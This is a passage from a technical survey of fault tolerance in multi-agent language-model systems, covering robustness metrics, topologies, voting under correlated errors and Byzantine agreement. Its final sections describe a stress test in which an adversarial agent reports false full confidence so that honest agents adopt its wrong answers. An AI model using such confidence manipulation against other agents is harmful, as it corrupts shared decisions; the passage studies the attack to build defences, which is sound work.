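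The choice of faults favours Flat, because five of the six faults in the main experiment occur at I4, the only injection point where Flat has a spare route. Its extra link carries a copy of the evidence made before the interceptor acts, so a fault at I4 leaves that copy intact. Flat's overall average therefore mostly reflects its performance at I4, and results for each injection point are more informative. The model comparison is also limited, because the provider and serving software change along with the model.

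### Robustness score and clean-conditional loss

Jia et al. and Zhou et al. consider only tasks or runs that succeed without the fault, to exclude tasks the system could not solve anyway.

The robustness score of Jia and colleagues is the share of tasks solved without faults that are still solved with a given fault:

Robustness score = tasks solved both without and with the fault ÷ tasks solved without the fault

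Zhou and colleagues measure the loss instead, and count only runs in which the fault took effect:

Clean-conditional loss = runs that fail under an applied fault although the matched clean run succeeds ÷ runs with an applied fault whose matched clean run succeeds

Suppose the sales system answers ten questions, once normally and once with the worker's message removed. On question 8, the planner finds the answer in an old report and never calls the worker, so there is no message to remove.

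| Questions | Clean run | Fault applied | Faulted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Right | Yes | Right |
| 4–7 | Right | Yes | Wrong |
| 8 | Right | No | Right |
| 9 | Wrong | Yes | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Yes | Wrong |

The system answers eight questions correctly in the clean runs and gets four of these right again (1–3 and 8), so its robustness score is 4/8, or 50%. The clean-conditional loss leaves out question 8. Four of the other seven fail, so the loss is 4/7, or about 57%.

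If the fault had been applied on every question, the two figures would add up to 100%. It was not applied on question 8, which makes the system look slightly more robust than it is. Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding tasks without tool calls from the tests of tool faults. Neither measure gives credit for question 9, which the system answers correctly only with the fault. Huang and colleagues compare average scores instead, so such gains offset losses on other tasks.

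Both measures assume that the system can solve any task it solved in the clean run, although that success may have been luck. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and a fault has no effect. The system will repeat only about 80% of its correct answers from the clean run when it is run again with the fault, so a harmless fault will produce a robustness score of about 80%.

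The distortion could be larger for Camel, which solves just over a third of its tasks with GPT-5. It probably solves some of those every time and others only occasionally, but Jia and colleagues ran each task once per condition, so their data don't show which are which. A second set of clean runs would show how far the score falls without any fault. Camel with GPT-5 also solved only about 95 tasks in the clean runs, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

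The three repetitions by Zhou and colleagues show how much results vary, but their formula still selects runs by a clean success that may have been lucky. Iannillo and colleagues avoid this selection by averaging the change in score over all pairs of runs, whatever the clean result. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) includes repetition in the measure itself. It runs single agents with failing tools and reports the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, with k set to two in the experiments. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 64%.

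### The mix of faults

An average over several faults also depends on how often each one occurs in the test. Jia and colleagues inject every fault type into each suitable task, which makes a message storm about as common as a hallucination. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench that alters the results of tool calls, weights its twelve fault types equally in its overall score. Faults are unlikely to occur in such even proportions in real systems.

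Iannillo and colleagues tried to match their mix of injected faults to failures seen in practice. They collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public projects that provide tools for agents, and had a model classify the failures described. In their mix, 71.2% of faults are explicit error messages, 19.1% are wrong or invalid content without an error message, and 9.7% are delays or missing replies. About 91% are permanent, meaning they recur on every call until somebody fixes the cause. The researchers warn that people tend to report persistent, reproducible faults, so the mix probably contains too many of them. The mix also covers only tool calls and doesn't measure how often agents mislead one another.

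The mix of faults can decide which system scores higher. Suppose system A survives 90% of explicit errors but only 20% of wrong content, while system B survives 70% and 60%. If both faults are equally common, B scores higher, by 65% to 55%. If explicit errors are four times as common, close to the ratio Iannillo and colleagues found, A scores higher, by 76% to 68%. Separate scores for each fault are therefore more useful than an average, since a designer can weight them by how often each fault is likely to occur in a particular system.

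## Pipelines, hierarchies and alternative paths for information

A system can recover from a lost or damaged message only if the information still exists somewhere and can reach the agents that need it. The system's topology largely determines whether both conditions hold before any model runs.

### The arithmetic of a chain

A pipeline succeeds only if every step succeeds. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the pipeline succeeds with probability pⁿ. When each step works 95% of the time, a four-step pipeline succeeds about 81% of the time and a ten-step pipeline about 60%.

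Suppose the sales system passes one message from planner to worker, one from worker to verifier, and one from verifier to a fourth agent that writes the report. Each message arrives intact 90% of the time, so all three arrive in 0.9³, or 73%, of runs. The designer then adds a direct link from the worker to the report writer, which also works 90% of the time. The worker's figure can now reach the report writer by this link or through the verifier. The verifier route has two links, so it works 81% of the time. If the worker received its instruction, both routes fail 0.19 × 0.10, or 1.9%, of the time, so the figure gets through 98.1% of the time. The worker receives its instruction in 90% of runs, so the system succeeds in 0.9 × 0.981, or 88%, of runs.

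Most of the remaining failures come from the planner's message to the worker, which still has only one route. Adding more links after the worker cannot raise the success rate above 90%, because a second path only helps with faults that occur after the paths divide.

The calculation also assumes that the two routes fail independently. If both use the same network connection, one outage removes both copies, and if the worker looked up the wrong quarter, both routes deliver the same wrong figure. Another assumption is that one intact copy is enough. That is true when the other copy is missing, but if the two copies show different figures, the report writer has to choose between them.

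A designer could instead release the report only if both copies arrive and agree. This blocks more wrong figures, but a single lost message then stops the report. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) claims to prove how much such double checks suppress errors when the mistakes are correlated.

### A second route for the evidence

The Flat topology that Zhou and colleagues built has almost the same shape as this example. Across all runs where a fault took effect, Flat completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical. Almost all the difference comes from faults at the evidence handoff, after the worker has produced its result.

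| Fault | Where it occurs | Flat's gain over Sequential | Flat's gain over Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Before the worker acts | Under 0.7 points | Under 0.7 points |
| Lost or corrupted observation | While the worker gathers information | Under 0.7 points | Under 0.7 points |
| Lost evidence | After the worker has finished | 66.5 points | 66.6 points |
| Corrupted evidence | After the worker has finished | 42.3 points | 41.3 points |

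When the evidence was lost, changing from Sequential to Flat rescued 584 failed runs and caused no new failures.

Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design, because in the main runs the interceptor never interferes with the copy on Flat's extra link. The scoring also widens the gap, because on some tasks a correct answer counts only if the expected evidence supports it. In a deployed system a fault could hit either link, so the gap between 53% and 3% is a poor estimate of how much an extra link would help.

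The experiment tests whether the deciding agent uses intact evidence when it has some, and the results vary by task. When the handoff was lost, Flat's success rate across the three models ranged from 92.7% to 100% on forum tasks, 78.9% to 100% on software repair, 42.9% to 100% on office work, and 0% to 53.3% on shopping.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a smaller test of what happens when a fault can reach the spare route. Flat succeeded in all 18 runs when corruption was limited to the ordinary handoff, but in none when it reached every path that carried evidence.

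Lost information can also return by a route that a diagram of the links would not show. In the site administration tasks, the worker reads pages in a loop, so it may see the missing information again on a later step. In 82 of 110 examined runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, under Sequential and Hierarchical, in which an observation was lost, the worker later received another table from the site. Of those 82 runs, 74 succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

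Under these two topologies, every run that lost the evidence handoff on the same tasks failed. The loop had already finished when the handoff was lost, and none of the 110 matching runs made another tool call. On the forum, software repair and office tasks, no later step fetched the information again after a request or observation was lost, and every matched run failed, including those with Flat.

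### Damaged evidence that still arrives

An extra route is less dependable when the message on the usual route arrives damaged but readable. The table shows how often Flat failed under two such faults.

| Tasks | Failures with part of the evidence missing | Failures with corrupted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 53.0% | 99.6% |
| Forum | 97.7% | 66.7% |
| Software repair | 100.0% | 3.1% |
| Office work | 100.0% | 33.3% |

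The missing evidence caused every software repair run to fail, although the direct branch had carried a complete copy to the deciding agent. Zhou and colleagues explain that these tasks explicitly require the evidence that the fault removed, which accounts for the severity of the fault but not for why the complete copy did not make up for it. One possible reason is that the verifier had already approved the shortened version, so the deciding agent had no obvious reason to consult the complete one. If the shortened version had been lost altogether, the agent would have had only the complete copy to work from. A reliability calculation based on two routes misses this difference because it counts an intact copy as a success whether or not the agent prefers it.

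The same weakness appears in the failures that remain. In the runs with complete detection records, 94.6% failed under Sequential and 32.1% under Flat, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. The extra link mostly removed failures that would have been easy to notice. Silent failures made up 18.6% of all failures under Sequential and 51.6% under Flat, and nearly all of them came from corrupted or incomplete evidence.

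A run may succeed even when an agent makes an error. In a further study with incomplete or corrupted evidence, Flat completed every faulted run, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The direct branch protected the final answer from this error but did not correct the agent, so anyone judging the verifier by the final results would have thought it reliable.

### A shared pool instead of an extra link

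MetaGPT's agents work in a fixed sequence, but they publish their messages to a pool that later agents can consult. If one agent leaves a requirement out of its message, a later agent may still find it in an earlier message.

Jia and colleagues removed essential information from agents' outputs and found that MetaGPT, whose agents share a message pool, kept a robustness score above 90%. Camel, in which two agents take turns exchanging messages and have no common store, scored about 67%. The researchers attribute the difference of roughly 25 points to the pool.

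The explanation is plausible, but the two systems were also doing different tasks, and chance variation between runs could lower Camel's score more than MetaGPT's. Running MetaGPT on the same problems with the pool switched off would be a better test.

The pool did not protect MetaGPT from a bad plan. When Jia and colleagues made the plan impossible to carry out, the robustness score dropped to 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3 and 55.9% with GPT-5. They attribute this to the rigid sequence, in which one planning error can stop all the work that follows. Agents can recover an earlier requirement from the pool, but not a correct plan that was never written. To get one, the system needs either a second planner or a way to send the plan back. Access to the original task can still help a later agent recognize that the plan is wrong, provided the agent is able to act on that.

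### Two structures called hierarchical

Huang and colleagues found that hierarchical systems were the most resilient. With one faulty agent, the average score on a 100-point scale fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. The ranking was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both ways of introducing errors. These results seem to contradict the experiment in which Hierarchical did no better than a simple chain and far worse than Flat.

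The two teams use the same names for different structures. Fault tolerance depends on what information reaches the agent that makes the final decision.

| Structure | What the final agent receives |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical, as in the debate system MAD | Several versions of the answer to the same sub-task, from different agents |
| Hierarchical, in the AutoGen experiment | One worker's evidence, by one route |
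| Flat, in the AutoGen experiment | One worker's evidence, by two routes |
| Flat, as in Camel | A partner's replies over several turns |
| Linear or Sequential | Whatever the previous agent passes on |

When one of MAD's debaters is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer, which Huang and colleagues give as their main explanation for the result. Zhou and colleagues' Hierarchical topology has one supervisor and one worker, so when the worker's evidence disappears, the supervisor has no other source for it. Evidence passes through this hierarchy as it would through a short chain, which fits the nearly identical success rates of the two.

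Huang and colleagues formally define a hierarchy as a tree in which every agent except the one at the top has exactly one superior. This definition does not distinguish between the two cases. A supervisor with a single worker satisfies it, and so does a supervisor whose ten workers all do different jobs. Neither arrangement ensures that anyone sees two answers to the same question.

They also suggest that hierarchies benefit from centralised decisions and clear lines of command, while flat groups suffer from a lack of leadership. The AutoGen experiment counts somewhat against this as a general explanation, because its supervisor has full authority and still fails when the evidence is lost. But the faults differ, and leadership might help more against an agent that keeps making mistakes than against a message that never arrives.

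The conflict over Flat can be resolved in a similar way. The AutoGen version adds a second route for one agent's work, which protects against faults that occur as the work is passed along. In MAD, a second debater repeats the work, which can also protect against a mistake by the first debater.

The averages of 5.5, 10.5 and 23.7 do not reflect structure alone. The systems also differed in their tasks and faulty roles, and injected errors sometimes improved the results. With GPT-3.5, MAD's score at judging chatbot answers rose by up to 12.1%, and such gains reduce the average drop for hierarchical systems. Task type mattered about as much as structure. Across all systems, programming scores fell by 22.6 points and translation scores by 4.7, probably because one wrong line can break a program while one awkward sentence barely changes a translation score.

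### What "17 times" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four multi-agent architectures in 260 configurations of models and tasks. In the independent architecture, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs. In the centralized one, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralized one, agents debate as peers, and the hybrid combines an orchestrator with some exchange between peers. According to the paper, independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized ones by a factor of 4.4, a the comparison often quoted to show how structure affects errors.

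These values measure what Kim and colleagues call trace-level error amplification, which they estimate by analysing the tokens, or small units of text, in the logs of each run. The measure is meant to capture how much extra work coordination failures cause, relative to a single agent, whose value is 1.0. The paper's main text describes the measure in words but gives no formula, so a reader cannot recompute 17.2 from the published success rates.

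The paper also defines a task-level measure, which is easier to interpret:

Task-level error amplification = error rate of the multi-agent system ÷ error rate of the single agent

The error rate is the share of tasks the system fails to solve. The last column below gives this rate, calculated from the average success rates in the paper.

| Architecture | Average success rate | Trace-level amplification | Task-level ratio from the averages |
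|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Kim and colleagues themselves give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the task-level measure, which may reflect a different way of averaging. On either calculation, independent agents fail somewhat more often than a single agent. They could not fail 17 times as often, because the single agent already fails on more than half of the tasks.

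Architectures with lower trace-level amplification do not reliably solve more tasks, either. The decentralized architecture has higher amplification than the centralized one but solves slightly more tasks. In the paper's statistical model, amplification does not significantly predict performance on its own. The researchers also use a single value per architecture for all six benchmarks, so the figures cannot be used to tell whether errors spread more readily in some kinds of task than in others.

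The independent architecture is an unusually weak form of redundancy. Its final step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's correct answer cannot replace another's wrong one. This design was deliberate, to isolate the effect of working in parallel. The result therefore shows the risk of combining answers without checking them, but provides little evidence about how well independent agents would do with a vote.

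Omitted context, where an agent fails to use information established earlier, occurred at a rate of 24.1% with independent agents and 8.3% with an orchestrator in a centralized architecture. The rate of logical contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. Coordination also caused errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in the centralized architecture and 12.4% in the hybrid.

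The study injected no faults, so all these errors arose in ordinary runs. The results show how much error the architectures produce and contain on their own.

### Dividing a task does not duplicate it

On financial analysis, the centralized architecture raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In one example, the first agent covered regulation and news, the second searched company filings and the third assessed the effect on operations. If the second agent misreads a filing, the other two have no reason to notice the error, because neither has looked at the filing.

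*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) develops this point mathematically. In classical work on unreliable circuits, a component can receive several copies of the same signal, so adding inputs helps to correct errors. Agents working on different subtasks don't supply such copies, and the final answer needs all of their parts. Their success rates therefore multiply as they would in a chain, even though the agents work side by side. If ten specialists each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed in only about 60% of runs.

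The paper asks how many of the facts that agents discover reach the agent at the top of the tree, which it calls the root. Suppose an agent that receives b findings keeps each of them in its summary with probability Cb^−δ. C is the chance that a lone finding survives one summary, and δ describes how quickly that chance falls as more findings compete for attention. A single agent that handles all N findings passes on, on average:

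N × CN^−δ = CN^(1−δ)

Now divide the findings equally among √N agents, whose summaries go to the root. Each agent has fewer findings to handle, but every finding has to survive two summaries:

N × [C(√N)^−δ]² = C²N^(1−δ)

The crowding penalty now applies twice, which exactly cancels the benefit of smaller contexts. The extra factor of C remains, and because C cannot exceed 1, another level can only lose information. More is lost if agents misunderstand their instructions. With k levels of summaries and a probability μ that each instruction is understood, the expected number of findings is C^k μ^(k−1) N^(1−δ).

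He estimated δ at 0.34 from 600 logs of a research agent, by tracking which web sources the agent found and which of those it later used. He estimated C from 16,082 searches. When a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn 57.1% of the time. He estimated μ at 0.939 from 1,012 of the logs that Cemri and colleagues annotated for their failure taxonomy. With these figures, a single agent handling 100 findings would carry forward about 12, and two levels would carry forward about 6.

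These estimates probably make an extra level look worse than it is. A search result that the agent didn't need counts as lost, although a good summary should leave it out. The value of C comes from one agent reading search results, and using it for an agent that summarises another agent's report is an assumption. A designer could raise C by requiring each worker to return its key figures in full.

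One reason to accept the loss in the model is that the root's context lasts for the whole task, so a mistake that enters it stays there, whereas a subordinate's context disappears when its job is done. If each item entering the root's context has a 2% chance of being wrong, the context stays free of errors in only 13% of runs with 100 items, but in 82% with ten summaries that have the same error rate. Unlike redundancy, this form of containment does not require agents to do the same work twice.

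That calculation assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. A worker that reads the wrong quarter's sales can put the wrong number in its summary, and once its context is discarded, the number can't be checked against it. The benefit is therefore largest for errors that the worker leaves out of its summary, such as a failed search or an abandoned line of reasoning. He also acknowledges that the model is too harsh because it counts any error in the root's context as a complete failure.

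The same paper examined 7,244 working sessions of the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex. The assistants handed work to another agent in only 7.8% of the sessions, and 74.5% of the steps in which they did so started just one agent. Parallel agents were therefore uncommon, and a second agent repeating the same work would have been rarer still.

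## Voting among redundant agents

When redundant agents give different answers to the same task, the system must choose one. The simplest method is a majority vote, which ordinary code can count without interpreting the question.

### Five independent workers

Suppose the sales system has five workers instead of one. Each looks up the third-quarter figure separately and gets it right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least three workers are wrong:

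- Exactly three wrong: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%
- Exactly four wrong: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
- All five wrong: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

A vote among five workers gives the wrong answer about 0.9% of the time, compared with 2.8% for three workers and 10% for a single worker. These figures are for the worst case, in which all the mistaken workers report the same wrong number. If three of the five workers make different mistakes, the two correct workers still form the largest group, so taking the most common answer gives the right result.

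Voting improves accuracy only if each worker is right more than half the time. If the workers' errors are also independent, the majority's error rate falls towards zero as the group grows, according to Condorcet's jury theorem. If each worker is right less than half the time, adding workers makes the majority less accurate. For example, five workers who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

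### How shared errors weaken the vote

Agents that run on the same model, or on models with similar training, may well misread the same question in the same way. Let r be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each of n agents is right with probability p, the share of correct votes varies from case to case with variance

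p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The first factor is the variance for independent agents. The second comes from the pairs, since each agent's errors overlap to degree r with those of n − 1 others. A group of m independent agents would have variance p(1 − p)/m, so the correlated group varies as much as an independent group of this size:

Effective number of agents = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

Five agents with a correlation of r = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent agents. Adding more agents cannot raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 2 in this case. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that a thousand agents with a correlation of only 0.1 count as about ten.

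The formula describes how widely the vote share varies, not how often the majority is wrong. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the difference with a group whose members sometimes all copy one answer and otherwise vote independently. The table compares that case with three others. In all four, each agent is right 90% of the time on average.

| How the errors arise | r | Wrong majority, five agents | Wrong majority, very large group |
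|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Agents are right 99% of the time on half the questions and 81% on the rest | 0.09 | 2.5% | 0% |
| On half the questions, all agents copy one answer | 0.5 | 5.4% | 5% |
| Agents are right 97% of the time on most questions but 27% on one question in ten | 0.49 | 8.8% | 10% |

The last two rows have almost the same correlation, yet a large group halves the error in one and does not reduce it in the other. *Odds Law* proves the general rule. If agents err independently once their shared influences are fixed, the error of a very large group equals the share of cases in which those influences make each agent more likely to be wrong than right. Questions that are only harder than average slow the improvement, while questions that mislead most agents limit how far the error can fall. A designer therefore cannot tell from r alone how much correlation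 reduces the benefit of redundancy.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. Its voting relies on errors that are close to independent. The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks need at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Single models in earlier tests usually managed five or six disks before their success rate collapsed.

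MAKER treats each move as a separate task for a fresh agent:

1. The program gives a model the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. If the reply exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, the program discards it and asks again.
3. Otherwise the reply counts as one vote for that exact move and position.
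4. The program keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. It then accepts that answer and passes the new position to the next agent.

To see how reliable this is, suppose that each vote is correct with probability p and that all wrong votes go to a single alternative, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original contains k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, which gives

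Chance that one step is right = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

The chance of completing all s steps is the chance of completing one step raised to the power s. With p = 0.99, (1 − p)/p is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by about 99.

| Required lead (k) | Error rate per step | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
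| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising k, the lead an answer needs to win the vote, from 3 to 4 adds roughly one vote per step. Meyerson and colleagues show that the lead needed for a fixed chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so tasks can become much longer without needing many more votes at each step.

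The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with k = 3. The model's error rate on replies of normal length was around 1 in 1,000, well below the 1 in 100 in the table. At that rate, the formula predicts about 0.001 errors in the whole run. The system completed all the moves without a mistake.

Errors in the run also appeared not to be fully independent. Most steps were settled after three votes, but one took 18 rounds, which would be extraordinarily unlikely if every step had the same error rate. The researchers also counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been one or two at most. They found considerably more when the program accepted long replies and repaired formatting mistakes, and fewer when it discarded malformed replies. They attributed this to badly formatted replies often coming from a model whose reasoning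 had already gone wrong, which made the answers suspect too. Discarding these replies helped by removing errors that would have coincided. It barely changed the average error rate, because such replies were rare.

### Tasks that divide into small steps

Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt included the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. The disk positions are all the next agent needs, and the program can compare two answers character by character. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program would solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test reliable execution.

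Each agent's share of the task also has to be small. An agent that is right on 99% of moves completes 100 moves without error only 37% of the time, and 1,000 moves about once in 23,000 attempts. Votes on long sequences rarely match, so the number of votes needed to reach a lead grows exponentially with the length of each agent's share. Checking ledger entries against invoices one by one would divide well. Deciding whether a company should enter a new market would be hard to divide because much of the work is finding out what the steps are, and two good answers would seldom match word for word. The researchers report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with agents that also propose and vote on how to divide the task, though this problem still has one exact answer.

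The most restrictive condition is that at every step the correct answer must be more likely than any particular wrong one. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes selects the correct answer in 23% of cases, and requiring a lead of four does so in 16%. One such step among a million would probably ruin the run, and more voting would make failure more likely. *LEAD* (2026) reports this pattern in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where the model converged on the same wrong move at certain hard steps regardless of the number of votes. The paper's remedy is to let the model look several moves ahead, which gives it new information that repeated voting does not.

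### How often models err together

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors directly. They asked 28 models to approve or reject 1,557 items from four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to arithmetic problems, reviewing short programs, and separating true answers from common misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, once without added randomness and three times with it, giving 174,384 votes in total.

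Repeated votes from one model were nearly identical, and taking the majority of three reduced the average loss by only 0.001. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that did not. These are latent correlations, between the hidden scores assumed to underlie the yes-or-no votes, so they cannot be used as r in the formula for the effective number of agents. For two agents that are each right 90% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.32, which makes five such agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

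In Li and Hai's simplest model, which treats all agents as alike, the majority would be wrong in about 5% of cases even with an unlimited number of agents. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the same minimum error rate for the best possible way of combining the votes, so under these assumptions a better counting rule would not remove it.

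Other panels of models show a similar overlap in errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

Repeating one model failed in Li and Hai's experiment but worked in MAKER, even though MAKER used less randomness, probably because the errors were of different kinds. When the MAKER team tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 puzzle steps, no step was wrong both times, which suggests that the model could do every step and made only occasional slips. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it each time. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports the same repetition when models predict how individual people would vote.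 Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the worst-served groups.

Using different models helps somewhat, but the benefit of using different model families is less clear. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. On items that deserved rejection, Li and Hai found no clear effect of family after adjusting for ability and task. Bugaud's figures are not adjusted for these factors, and his largest family includes several fine-tuned versions of one base model, which are probably unusually similar. Designers who can test candidate models on past cases can measure shared errors directly instead of inferring them from who made the models.

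### When the majority loses to its best member

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model taking part. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was correct on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was correct on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

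Majority voting among the 15 models was almost ten points more accurate than the average model, and it beat 11 of them individually. The researchers nevertheless conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. They are partly right, since the models average about 75% accuracy, and a majority would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent. Voting did worse than the best model partly because a model with 58% accuracy counted as much as one with 90%. Voting is therefore a reasonable choice only for someone who does not know which model is best.

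On 98.4% of the benchmark's questions, at least one model was right, which the researchers take as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because 15 agents guessing at random among four options would produce at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

Designers can change the number of votes required for approval as well as the panel's membership. If a false approval does much more harm than a false rejection, a panel can require four votes out of five. Li and Hai chose thresholds this way using half of their items and tested them on the other half. On their scale, the average loss was 60.25 with a simple majority, 52.50 with thresholds chosen as if errors were independent, and 50.77 with thresholds that accounted for correlation. Most of the improvement came from accounting for the difference in harm, which does not require measuring correlation.

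### Members that may send anything

The faults discussed so far have been unintentional errors. In distributed computing, a Byzantine fault is one in which a member of the system may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different members. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors.

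Suppose that agents A, B and C must all use the same sales figure and have no central program to decide it. A is faulty and sends 4.2 million to B but 3.9 million to C. B and C then tell each other what they received. B would see the same messages if A had sent 4.2 million to both and C had misreported it, so B cannot tell whether A or C is faulty. Adding a fourth agent, D, solves this. B, C and D tell each other what A sent, and each takes the majority of the three reports. If only A is faulty, all three have the same reports and reach the same result. If only C is faulty, B and D still get A's true figure by a majority of two to one.

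When agents cannot sign messages in a way that proves who wrote them, n agents can guarantee agreement despite f Byzantine members only if n is at least 3f + 1, so fewer than a third may be faulty. Agreement means that all honest agents end up with the same value, which must be the value sent if the sender is honest. It does not guarantee that the value is true.

In many systems built on language models, such as MAKER, one trusted program collects the votes, so everyone gets the same count. Correct agents then need only outnumber the faulty ones. A stricter limit on faulty agents applies when agents exchange answers directly and each decides for itself.

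### Six faulty agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a method, CP-WBFT, that works when 85.7% of the agents, or six out of seven, are Byzantine. This appears to far exceed the classical limit.

The agents in these tests try to agree on the correct answer to a question, either a school mathematics problem or a request that tests whether a model recognises what is safe to answer. CP-WBFT attaches a confidence score to each answer, using one of two probes. The prompt-level probe asks the agent to write a number between 0 and 1 after its answer. The hidden-level probe reads the model's internal activations while it answers and passes them to a small classifier. The classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, estimates the chance that this answer is right.

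Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The system then selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties, so one confident agent can outvote six unsure ones. With the hidden-level probe, the selected answer was right on every question in every topology. With the prompt-level probe, it was right on 90–100% of the mathematics problems but only 20–40% of the safety questions.

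The "Byzantine" agents in the tests of the prompt-level probe are weaker models with no instruction to lie. GPT-4o mini plays the one honest agent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo plays the six faulty ones. The researchers selected ten questions per task on which the stronger model does well and the weaker one does badly. Even so, about 70% of the seven agents' first answers to the mathematics problems were correct in the fully connected network. The honest agent can account for at most 14 percentage points of that, so the supposedly faulty agents must have been right most of the time.

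The experiment does not contradict the theorem. The theorem covers every possible behaviour, including false reports of confidence, whereas the experiment tests one fairly benign behaviour on ten questions at a time. The theorem also assumes that agents have no independent way to tell a good value from a bad one, but a probe trained on marked answers gives them one. Finally, agreement among the honest agents is trivial when there is only one of them. The group as a whole did not always agree either. In a star-shaped network with a faulty agent at the centre, only two of the seven agents ended with the right answer under the hidden-level probe, although the selected answer was right every time. The experiment does show that a good estimate of confidence can identify one strong model in a group of weak ones.

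### Letting the receiver judge

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) tested CP-WBFT with a faulty agent that lies about its confidence. The system had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that gave a weak model's answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0. One faulty agent in seven is well within the classical limit, but the strong agents' accuracy on 100 mathematics problems fell from about 80% to between 41% and 50% because they adopted the adversary's answers.

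The attack works when agents report their own confidence. The hidden-level probe would be harder to manipulate, but it has to be run by someone trustworthy with access to each model's internals, which commercial providers generally do not offer.

Lee and colleagues propose Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent uses its own model to score the answers it receives. The agent drops up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own answer, and then revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for several rounds. The network must have enough links that removing F incoming messages per agent never splits it into isolated groups. On the same problems, the majority answer after six rounds was right in 79–80% of cases, compared with 35–43% under CP-WBFT.

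A further test used four copies of the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries on competition mathematics. Self-Anchored Consensus reached 93.3% and CP-WBFT 10%. But the four strong agents had solved every problem before exchanging any messages, so a trusted program counting the first answers would have scored 100%. The exchange lowered accuracy somewhat here, though this test does not show whether discussion helps in general. The comparison suggests using a central count wherever the design allows one.

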